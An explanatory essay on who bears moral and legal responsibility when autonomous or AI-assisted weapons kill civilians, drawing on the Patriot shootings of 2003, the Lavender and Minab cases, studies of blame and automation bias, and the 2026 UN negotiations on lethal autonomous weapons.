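The commander who sends a weapon to search among 40 vehicles relies on software that other people trained and an error rate that other people measured, some of them years earlier. If the weapon destroys a bus, others besides him could have prevented it.

### Ten stages of one attack

Suppose the bus had irrigation pipes on its roof, and the software classified it as a rocket launcher with its tubes raised. In this invented case, the attack began with a requirement that a staff officer wrote six years earlier.

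| Stage | Decision | What the person knows | What the person could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement (staff officer) | The weapon must find 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flag at most 2 per cent of other vehicles | How launchers operate, but not where anyone will use the weapon | Demand a stricter limit, or a radio link for calling off attacks |
| Training data (contractor) | Which pictures to collect and how to label them | That few pictures show loaded buses, but not whether this matters | Photograph more civilian traffic |
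| Model (engineer) | How closely a vehicle must resemble a launcher before the software flags it | How many launchers a stricter setting would miss, but not what is at stake in any attack | Choose the stricter setting |
| Testing (test officer) | Which vehicles and landscapes to use | The results, and that no test vehicle carried pipes | Add farm traffic, or put the omission on page one of the report |
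| Purchase (official) | Whether the results justify buying the weapon | The summary of the test report | Refuse, or pay for more tests |
| Rules of engagement (senior commander and lawyers) | Where and when forces may use it | The law and the error rate, but not the particular areas | Require a fresh look at each area before launch |
| Target list (intelligence analyst) | Which areas to propose | A six-hour-old report of three launchers | Ask for another flight, or note that a bus route crosses the area |
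| Approval (commander) | Whether to attack this area | The list entry, the error rate, and how many other entries are waiting | Narrow the search, wait or refuse |
| Launch (operator) | Whether to carry out the order | The boundaries and the time limit | Query the order |
| Final selection (nobody) | Which vehicle to hit | Nobody is watching | Nothing, unless an operator has a working link |

The people at the start of the chain have the most control over how the weapon behaves but know the least about any particular attack. The operator knows exactly where the weapon is going but can no longer change what it was trained on, for example by adding pictures of buses.

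Some early decisions that look technical determine how much danger civilians will face. Suppose the engineer's stricter setting would find 85 per cent of launchers and wrongly flag only 0.5 per cent of other vehicles. Among the 3 launchers and 37 other vehicles, the expected number of wrong attacks would fall from 0.74 to about 0.19, while the expected number of launchers destroyed would fall from 2.85 to 2.55. Many commanders would accept destroying 0.3 fewer launchers on average in exchange for about a quarter as many wrong attacks, but they might not if the launchers were about to fire on a city. The engineer has to choose a setting without knowing which situation the commander will face, and the commander may never learn that there was a choice.

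### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for a result when many government officials contributed to it. A responsibility gap is a different problem, but both can leave the relatives of the bus passengers with nobody to blame.

Perhaps the contractor was a little lazy about buses, the test officer mentioned the missing pipes only in an annex, and the official didn't read annexes. Then all three are somewhat to blame, but none of them did anything as bad as firing at a bus. Or perhaps the test officer invented half his results, and the army has since lost the records. Then someone is to blame, but nobody can trace him. There is a gap in responsibility only if everyone took proper care and the weapon destroyed the bus anyway.

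These situations need different remedies. Better records would expose the dishonest test officer, but they would not identify a culprit if there wasn't one. If each person has only a small share of the responsibility, it may help to give one person the job of asking whether the tests covered the kind of traffic that drives through the area on the target list, since nobody in the table has that job.

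A person is not always less to blame for a failure because others contributed to it. Suppose the army will withdraw a weapon only if both of its safety officers object. Both notice that the tests left out loaded buses, and neither objects. Each can truthfully say that his objection alone would have changed nothing, so on Himmelreich's demanding definition of control, neither controlled whether the weapon entered service. But if that excused them both, an organisation could make its members blameless by requiring more signatures. It is more plausible that each is to blame for his silence, and that the two of them controlled the outcome together.

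### Officers, organisations and states

The philosopher Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). He thinks the military chain of command already solves much of the problem, because it divides responsibility between levels and restricts the freedom of those lower down. If an autonomous weapon operates within this hierarchy, its developers and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does. In the bus case, roughly speaking, each person would be responsible for one row of the table.

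This assigns blame wherever somebody did a job badly, and it provides some explanation, because each person can say what he decided and why. It works less well if every job was done tolerably and the harm came from how the jobs fitted together. Schulzke could answer that fitting them together is also a job, which belongs to the most senior people. That seems right, but it means that a minister or general may deserve more blame for the bus than anyone in the table.

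Isaac Taylor, in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021), assumes for the sake of argument that no individual is responsible and argues that a group could be. Philosophers who believe in group agents point out that an organisation can have aims and procedures that belong to no individual member. The three officers whose voting rule led them to send an aircraft, though two of them opposed sending it, were a small example. An army that buys weapons on the basis of summaries could also be to blame for doing so, even if each official followed the procedure he inherited.

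Taylor's solution mainly lets people blame an army, which can respond by changing its procedures. But an army does not suffer any more than a robot does, so the solution fails if Sparrow is right that only a being that can suffer can properly be blamed. If he is wrong, we need to explain why people may blame an army but not a weapon. The best explanation is probably that an army contains people who can see a villager's life as a reason to change the procedures, and a weapon does not. Taylor is also interested in the "military-industrial complex", the network of armed forces and arms companies. This network looks less like one agent than an army does, because a ministry and a dozen competing firms have no common way of making decisions.

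The lawyer Rebecca Crootof is more concerned with compensating victims. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must pay compensation rather than go to prison. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she proposed that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians.

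Under the wider proposal, the families of the bus passengers would receive compensation even if everyone had been careful. A ministry that expected to destroy seven vehicles wrongly in ten missions would also have to budget for compensation, which might encourage it to buy the radio link. But a rich state could treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, and no court can easily make a powerful state pay. A government could also compensate a family without ever admitting why the weapon hit the bus.

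### The pilot and the icon

People often propose requiring a person to approve each attack, so that a human still makes the decision. Sparrow questioned this in 2007, and he also expected armies to drop the requirement eventually. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets data from radar and other sensors and displays each object as a moving icon. The icon shows what the object probably is, whether it is friend or foe, how dangerous it is, and where it is likely to go. The pilot decides whether to fire, but he relies on the computer's classification. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong.

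The pilot's responsibility depends on whether he could check the computer's classification of the aircraft. If he had ten minutes and a good camera, he could have looked. If he had four seconds and the aircraft was beyond the horizon, he could only accept the classification or ignore it. By approving, he still made a decision to trust the computer, but he added no evidence about that aircraft.

People often don't check a computer's advice even when they can. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite contrary evidence, and to overlook what the computer doesn't report. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it did not report, and some followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments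 in front of them showed the opposite. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring.

A person who accepts a computer's answer without checking it is usually being sensible if the computer has been right 99 times out of 100 and checking takes an hour. But a commander who counts on that person as a safeguard needs them to catch the mistake in the hundredth case, when they are least likely to expect one.

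In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame even though he had little control over the failure. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap because people blame the wrong person rather than having nobody to blame. The operator has not agreed to take the blame and receives no prestige in return, unlike the general who signs Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque.

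### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore had reason to think that they were under attack.

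Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was following its rules for self-defence and that "no single cause was to blame". The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have told the battery that the aircraft was friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure and that the equipment seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally. The investigators also blamed the Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the training. The American inquiry concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

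FlightGlobal also reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode". The phrase referred to the state of the battery's communications and does not mean that the Patriot selected its targets without the crew.

A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes another incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, which would fit two engagements of friendly aircraft and nine of Iraqi missiles.

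The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined these incidents and published a summary of its classified report. "The operating protocol was largely automatic," the board wrote, as quoted in MIT Technology Review. According to SpaceNews, the board thought that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a larger part in choosing targets.

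Training made this worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". A crew with full formal power to hold fire could still be badly prepared to recognise when it should.

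The panel was not surprised by the identification problem but was "puzzled" that it had never received a robust fix, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. That suggests some blame for people well above the crews, though it does not show who they were. Anyone who knew about the problem and could have funded a fix had more time to think than an officer with a supposed missile approaching. A CNAS report (2017) calls the causes "a complex mix of human and machine failures", and McCarthy's MIT thesis analyses the loss of the Tornado as a failure of the whole system.

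The Patriot cases are therefore good evidence that a crew's presence may not be much of a safeguard. They are weaker evidence for Elish's crumple zone, because the official inquiries did not blame the crew that shot down the Tornado. If anything, the inquiries found causes in so many places that it is hard to tell who should have answered for the two deaths.

### Software that proposes targets

Neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC counts a decision-support system as an autonomous weapon, because a person approves the targets it proposes. If that person hardly looks at them before approving, the distinction may be mostly formal.

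The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Gaza. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. At that speed, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. Such a check might catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would be unlikely to catch a man who merely shared a militant's name.

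The Israeli army disputes this. It says that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, that it does not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It has described another system, the Gospel, as a way of producing targets quickly. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. That figure is not a count of approved attacks, because software can detect a vehicle without anyone attacking it. The army and its critics agree that software helped to find targets but disagree about how carefully people checked the results, which a rule requiring checks doesn't settle.

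There is more evidence about an American attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) says two Tomahawks killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. The newspaper's account of what went wrong comes from unnamed officials who took part in an internal Pentagon investigation.

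Years earlier, American intelligence had classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, the school and the military base had separate entrances and walls between them, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification then went into Maven, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day of the war.

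American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the officials, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. By then the Pentagon had left only one person on the ten-person Central Command team that was supposed to reduce harm to civilians, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school. Some of the command's staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

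So some of the staff seem to have left a check to the software, while the software's maker thought that check was the government's job. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10 entries in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and that each of three reviewers catches nine mistakes out of ten. If they look at independent evidence, a given mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three, and the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.01. If the second and third reviewers look only at the record that misled the first, they catch nothing new, and the expected number is 1, even though the list still carries three approvals.

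No available reporting shows that an AI system decided to attack a school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out, although Livingstone's March article in Military Times is titled *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The head of Central Command says that people kept the final authority. Outdated records could have caused the same mistake without any AI, as they have in earlier wars. The officials complain that people relied too much on the software, and the public can't judge how much difference that made until the Pentagon publishes its findings. In October 2026, its leaders planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

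A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the attack was a war crime. NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission concluded the school building was "the intended point of impact", and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the base next door. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission also said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its findings are not binding. The mission called for full reparations, but when it reported in September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Crootof's wider scheme would require payment for the children's deaths without waiting for agreement on who was at fault.

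### A bad record and a narrow task

The Tomahawks at Minab seem to have done what their users programmed them to do. The signatories of the 2015 open letter wanted people to choose targets, and people had chosen this particular building, which they identified as a "Revolutionary Guard facility". If the officials' account is right, they did not decide to attack a school.

By contrast, a commander might give an autonomous weapon a narrow mandate to attack any air-defence radar of a certain type that is transmitting inside a fenced base during the next ten minutes. A drone has just shown him that the base contains no civilians. As with the three tanks in the walled yard, he can't say which radar the weapon will hit. But he knows much more about what will blow up and who is nearby than the people who approved the Minab strike apparently did. The weapon also would not have attacked the school,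 because a school does not emit radar signals.

The comparison shows that human selection of the particular target is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to rest on a well-informed human decision. It does not show that autonomous weapons are safer, since the commander was careful and the planners at Minab were not. If the planners had looked at a recent picture of the school, they would have had no reason to send a missile there, and a careless commander could send the radar-hunting weapon over a city for two hours.

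Making people enter coordinates still has some value because it creates a moment when somebody could look at the building, and others can fairly blame him if he doesn't. Investigators could also follow the records at Minab from the old classification to the analyst's note to the target list. When a weapon destroys a bus because its software reacted to pipes on the roof, the mistake happens after the last person has looked, and even the engineers may struggle to find its cause.

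### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that people assign blame somewhat differently to humans and machines. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, reports three studies based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Participants read a story in which a missile strike would prevent a suicide bombing but put a child's life at risk. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI must then launch or cancel it, depending on the version of the story.

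In the first study, 720 online participants each read about one agent making one decision. They said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated how much blame the agent deserved, from 0 to 100. The researchers used the participants' explanations to identify those who rejected the idea that a machine could be judged morally, for example because it was "merely programmed". That was 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. The other 71 and 49 per cent accepted the idea (72 and 51 per cent in a later version of the paper). The researchers excluded those who rejected it from the analysis, so the results describe only people willing to judge a machine.

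Twenty-six per cent of those who read about the pilot thought it wrong of him to cancel, and 15 per cent thought it wrong of him to launch. The figures for the machines were 20 per cent for cancelling and 28 per cent for launching. After allowing for the average differences between agents and between decisions, the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines got 7.2 points less. The effect is small, but a second study of 549 people, which compared only the AI and the pilot, found a similar one of 9.6 points.

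Asked beforehand what the agent should do, between 80 and 83 per cent of participants favoured launching, whether they had read about a human or a machine. Malle and colleagues think that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, which gave him an excuse if he launched and made it harder to justify cancelling. In a third study, an ordinary pilot got over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but the gap was only 8.5 points for a pilot whose commanders had given him full authority to decide. This supports their explanation, although the comparison fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

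This matters for human approval because the pilot who cancelled did roughly what people hope a human in the chain will do. He saw a child and refused to fire, against the wishes of everyone above him. If soldiers expect more blame for refusing than for launching, some will launch. In the story, however, cancelling might allow a suicide bombing, and people might judge the pilot quite differently if he had refused to bomb a school.

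Newer studies differ on how people divide blame between humans and machines. Kneer and Christen, in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's aircraft that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), found a pattern closer to Elish's crumple zone. When a person and a car's software shared control and both failed to prevent a crash, participants blamed the person more than the software.

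The difference may arise because, in the stories, Sparrow's aircraft knows that the soldiers are surrendering and kills them for reasons of its own, while the car fails to stop. A weapon that confuses a bus with a rocket launcher is more like the car, so an operator who was watching and also missed the mistake would probably get most of the blame.

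## Rules that require a human decision

An operator who will probably take the blame for a mistaken attack should at least have a real say in the decision to attack. Requiring someone to press a button does not guarantee this, because the approval may be a formality. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" want more than a button press, but the phrase doesn't specify what else is required.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

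1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If there were good reason not to attack, it would not attack.
2. Tracing: what the system does can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold him to account for it. It is enough if he is in a position to understand these things.

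They adapted the conditions from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is his own and responds to reasons. A man who shuts a door against the cold, but would have left it open for someone coming in behind him, has this control, unlike a sleepwalker who shuts the same door.

The "system" includes people and procedures as well as the weapon. A missile therefore doesn't have to weigh reasons itself, as long as its planners do and it carries out their plan, and nobody has to steer it. But a man with his finger on the button may lack meaningful control if nothing he can see would ever stop him from pressing it.

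### Three weapons and two conditions

Suppose planners fire a cruise missile at a barracks based on a photograph taken that morning. If the photograph had shown children in the yard, they would have chosen another target. They know what the missile does and that they will have to answer for the strike. They satisfy both conditions, even though the missile would hit those coordinates no matter what was there.

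If the officials' account is right, the Minab attack did not meet the first condition, because the evidence that the building was a school never reached anyone who would have acted on it. It is doubtful that the attack met the second, since some of the staff relied on the software to notice old records. On this theory, the people who chose the target did not have meaningful control over the attack.

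A missile that spends two hours searching for any warship of one class is a mixed case. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 100 such searches it would find a ship the commander wanted to sink 90 times and a ship he would rather spare 10 times. Four of the ten are neutral ships, and the missile's receiver recognises three of them by their radar. The other six are enemy warships that have surrendered or are picking up survivors, which the missile cannot detect. The result would match the commander's wishes in 93 searches out of 100, but mainly because ships he would rather spare are rare at sea. The missile would spare only 3 of the 10 it found.

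The commander can improve on this with the same missile by limiting the search to fifteen minutes, in waters that a patrol plane has just photographed. Perhaps only one search in 100 would then lead the missile to a ship he would rather spare. His judgment before launch would make up for most of what the missile can't detect. This is probably the best argument for legal limits on the area and duration of a search.

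Such limits help much less with a weapon that searches for people in a town. Suppose it targets anyone carrying a rifle. The man it finds may be a policeman, a shopkeeper guarding his stock, or a soldier who is a second away from surrendering. Reasons to spare someone are common in a town, and a camera can't detect most of them. Yet the second condition may still be fully met, because a person can be answerable for an attack that fails the first. If the maker's account is right, whoever launched the drones at the field near Bakhmut knew that they would kill everyone in it.

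The theory needs to specify whose reasons count, because those drones arguably responded perfectly to the reasons of the people who launched them, who wanted everyone in the field dead. If only the commander's aims count, a commander who wants a massacre has meaningful control over a weapon that massacres a town. If only good reasons count, a murderer has no meaningful control over his own knife, which is absurd. It seems better to ask whether the people and the weapon together *could* respond to the reasons that the rules of war make relevant, whether or not the user cares about them. By this test, the murderer controls his knife, because he could have stopped when he saw that his victim was a child. Nobody has meaningful control over the weapon once it is loose in the town, because neither it nor anyone else can respond to a man who drops his rifle.

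### What the Pentagon requires

The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The update the White House ordered in June 2026 may change this wording. US officials have said that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. They want people involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive also requires the weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request instructions.

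This standard presupposes that someone can decide on a killing by deciding on a rule, such as "attack any warship in this area."

The directive's flexibility is useful when missiles are seconds from a ship. The appropriate human judgment may then be the decision to switch the guns to automatic, because the crew could not approve each shot in time to save the ship. But the directive sets no minimum level of human judgment. A commander accused of exercising too little can answer that it was appropriate in the circumstances, and that would be hard to disprove. The directive is also the department's own policy, so a later administration can rewrite it without outside approval.

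### What the ICRC wants to ban

The ICRC has proposed firmer limits to a group of government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans such mines.

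For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, because a weapon programmed to target the bus might attack it after it has gone back to carrying civilians. Since 2021 the ICRC has also recommended limits on how long such weapons operate, over what area and on what scale.

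These proposals make sense if a decision made in advance covers a later attack only while the facts behind it still hold. A warship will still be a warship in two hours, but a soldier may have been wounded or captured by then. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would pose no serious risk of killing someone the law protects. It also worries that police would adopt such weapons and that criminals and armed groups would obtain them.

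The ban is harder to justify by arguing that matching people to a profile insults their dignity. The ICRC would let an autonomous weapon kill the three or four people usually inside a tank. The second lieutenant died in a command vehicle that nobody had picked out, and the ban would not protect him either if the vehicle was military by nature. If it wrongs people to be selected by a sensor, it is odd that being inside an armoured vehicle would change that. A stronger argument for the ban is that a person's status can change quickly.

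### What the experts agreed

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch diplomat. Its members had to describe the weapons before proposing rules for them, which again raised the difference between choosing a target and approving a description of one.

Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch put the group's understanding on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified, from a category of targets within which the system determines what to attack. A weapon that selects targets within a category still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, although people chose the category. He also said that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever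 its designers built it for. A missile that can search for a ship to attack would therefore seem to count even when its crew fires it at one known frigate, whereas the Pentagon would consider what the crew intended.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft the group was working from in December 2025, describes what human control would involve. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for instance by learning while it operates, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it deactivates itself. On this view, the human mainly decides about effects, much as Himmelreich's commander controls a risk without controlling which vehicle the weapon hits.

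The adopted text is weaker. It keeps the requirement of human control and judgement, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. The cuts removed references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August the ICRC had called the requirements of predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. A commander can't decide on the effects of a weapon if he can't predict them.

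Engineers use "traceability" to mean the ability to reconstruct where an AI system's data came from and how the system reached its output. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the sessions, a British delegate explains that the word generally does not refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. States could thus still accept Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition despite the loss of the word, although without such a reconstruction it will be harder to find the person who made a mistake.

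Another provision on understanding also changed late. Under an earlier draft, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and likely effects. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that an understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the revised text states need only ensure that the capabilities and effects *can* be understood. The philosophers also accept a person who is merely in a position to understand. That is enough to blame a commander who never read the manual, but it does not make his decision to launch well informed.

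The draft of December 2025 also declares that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This is useful as law because it stops a government from arguing that its software was responsible. It would not help establish who was to blame for the death of the farmer with the new trailer, since nobody had transferred responsibility for that to anything.

The standards give different results for the three weapons. The last column uses the expert group's July 2026 draft, as the ICRC described it.

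| Weapon | Tracking and tracing | Pentagon directive | ICRC proposal | Expert group's July draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile sent to coordinates | Both hold if the planners have good, recent information | Allowed, as semi-autonomous | Not covered | Not covered |
| Missile that searches for a warship | Tracking is partial, and better in a small area | Allowed with "appropriate" judgment | Allowed within limits | Allowed if users can anticipate and limit the effects |
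| Weapon that hunts people in a town | Tracking fails, tracing may hold | No specific ban | Banned | No specific ban |

The general law of war still applies where there is no specific ban. None of the three special standards would have done much to protect the children at Minab, because people had selected the building as a target.

### Why some states oppose binding rules

The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the reasons Russia gave in September at a meeting to prepare for the treaty's Review Conference. Russia holds that the law of war already applies in full and that nobody has given a convincing argument for additional, preventive restrictions. It thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to decide what form it should take. According to a Reuters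 report in ThePrint, the United States also argues that existing law is sufficient.

A commander who sends a weapon that can't recognise civilians into a crowded town already breaks existing law, and a new treaty would not make him more careful if he ignores the old ones. But the existing rules on targeting concern whom an attack may hit and what precautions the attacker must take. They don't require a person to choose the target, so they don't protect human decisions if those matter for their own sake and not just because they prevent mistakes.

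Even someone who cares only about mistakes might prefer a specific ban, because it is easier to apply. Investigators could show that a target profile describes people much more easily than they could show that a commander took too few precautions. However, inspectors would have trouble enforcing the ban in advance, because a state could comply in peacetime and load a new profile on the first day of a war.

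Russia's claim about reducing harm is harder to answer, because a complete ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people would also forbid one that endangered civilians less than soldiers would. Simpson and Müller would permit such a weapon. The ICRC answers that such a case is difficult to find in practice. The most promising candidate seems to be a gun guarding an empty strip of land between two armies, since civilians have no reason to be there. But soldiers have crossed the Korean demilitarised zone on foot to defect, and a gun that fired at anyone who entered would kill them. Advocates of the gun would have to show that it could recognise a defector, or that someone able to do so would be watching.

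Türkiye objected more to what the agreed text might become. Its delegate said that the references to control and judgement create no standard beyond existing law, and that nobody should read them as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also did not want the group's work to be a step towards a binding treaty, and did not want to be made to share source code or training data. Its point about constant control is reasonable, but it hardly counts against the ICRC's proposals, which would let a weapon search for warships by itself. The worry about source code is harder to accommodate, because a state that keeps its software secret is asking others to take its word that people can predict what the weapon will do.

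### The vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution that called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Hürriyet reports this as a UN General Assembly vote, but Anews specifies that it took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state. The full Assembly votes on the committee's texts afterwards. It adopted the previous year's resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). These resolutions express the opinion of the states that vote for them and do not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

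The United States had voted differently in December 2023, when, according to Common Dreams, it supported the Assembly's resolution. But that resolution was much less demanding. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that it stressed the urgency of the problem and requested a report on governments' views. A state could consistently vote for a report and against negotiations, so the two votes don't prove that American policy on the weapons themselves had changed.

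The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it start negotiating a set of rules. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure led to several formal meetings being cancelled, and that the final talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

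The states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The expert group will meet again in 2027 and 2028, and will then recommend what legal form the accord should take. According to Anews, the group's mandate is to work on how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside "other possible measures". The work on existing law suits governments that think this law is enough, while the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons aimed at people would have to be considered under "other possible measures".

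Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both may be right, but Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the issues the experts had left unsettled. The states that oppose a treaty can also block one in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026.

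Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left the slow talks under the same convention and wrote their own treaty. Most of the world joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could contain the ICRC's ban in full, but it would bind only the states that joined.
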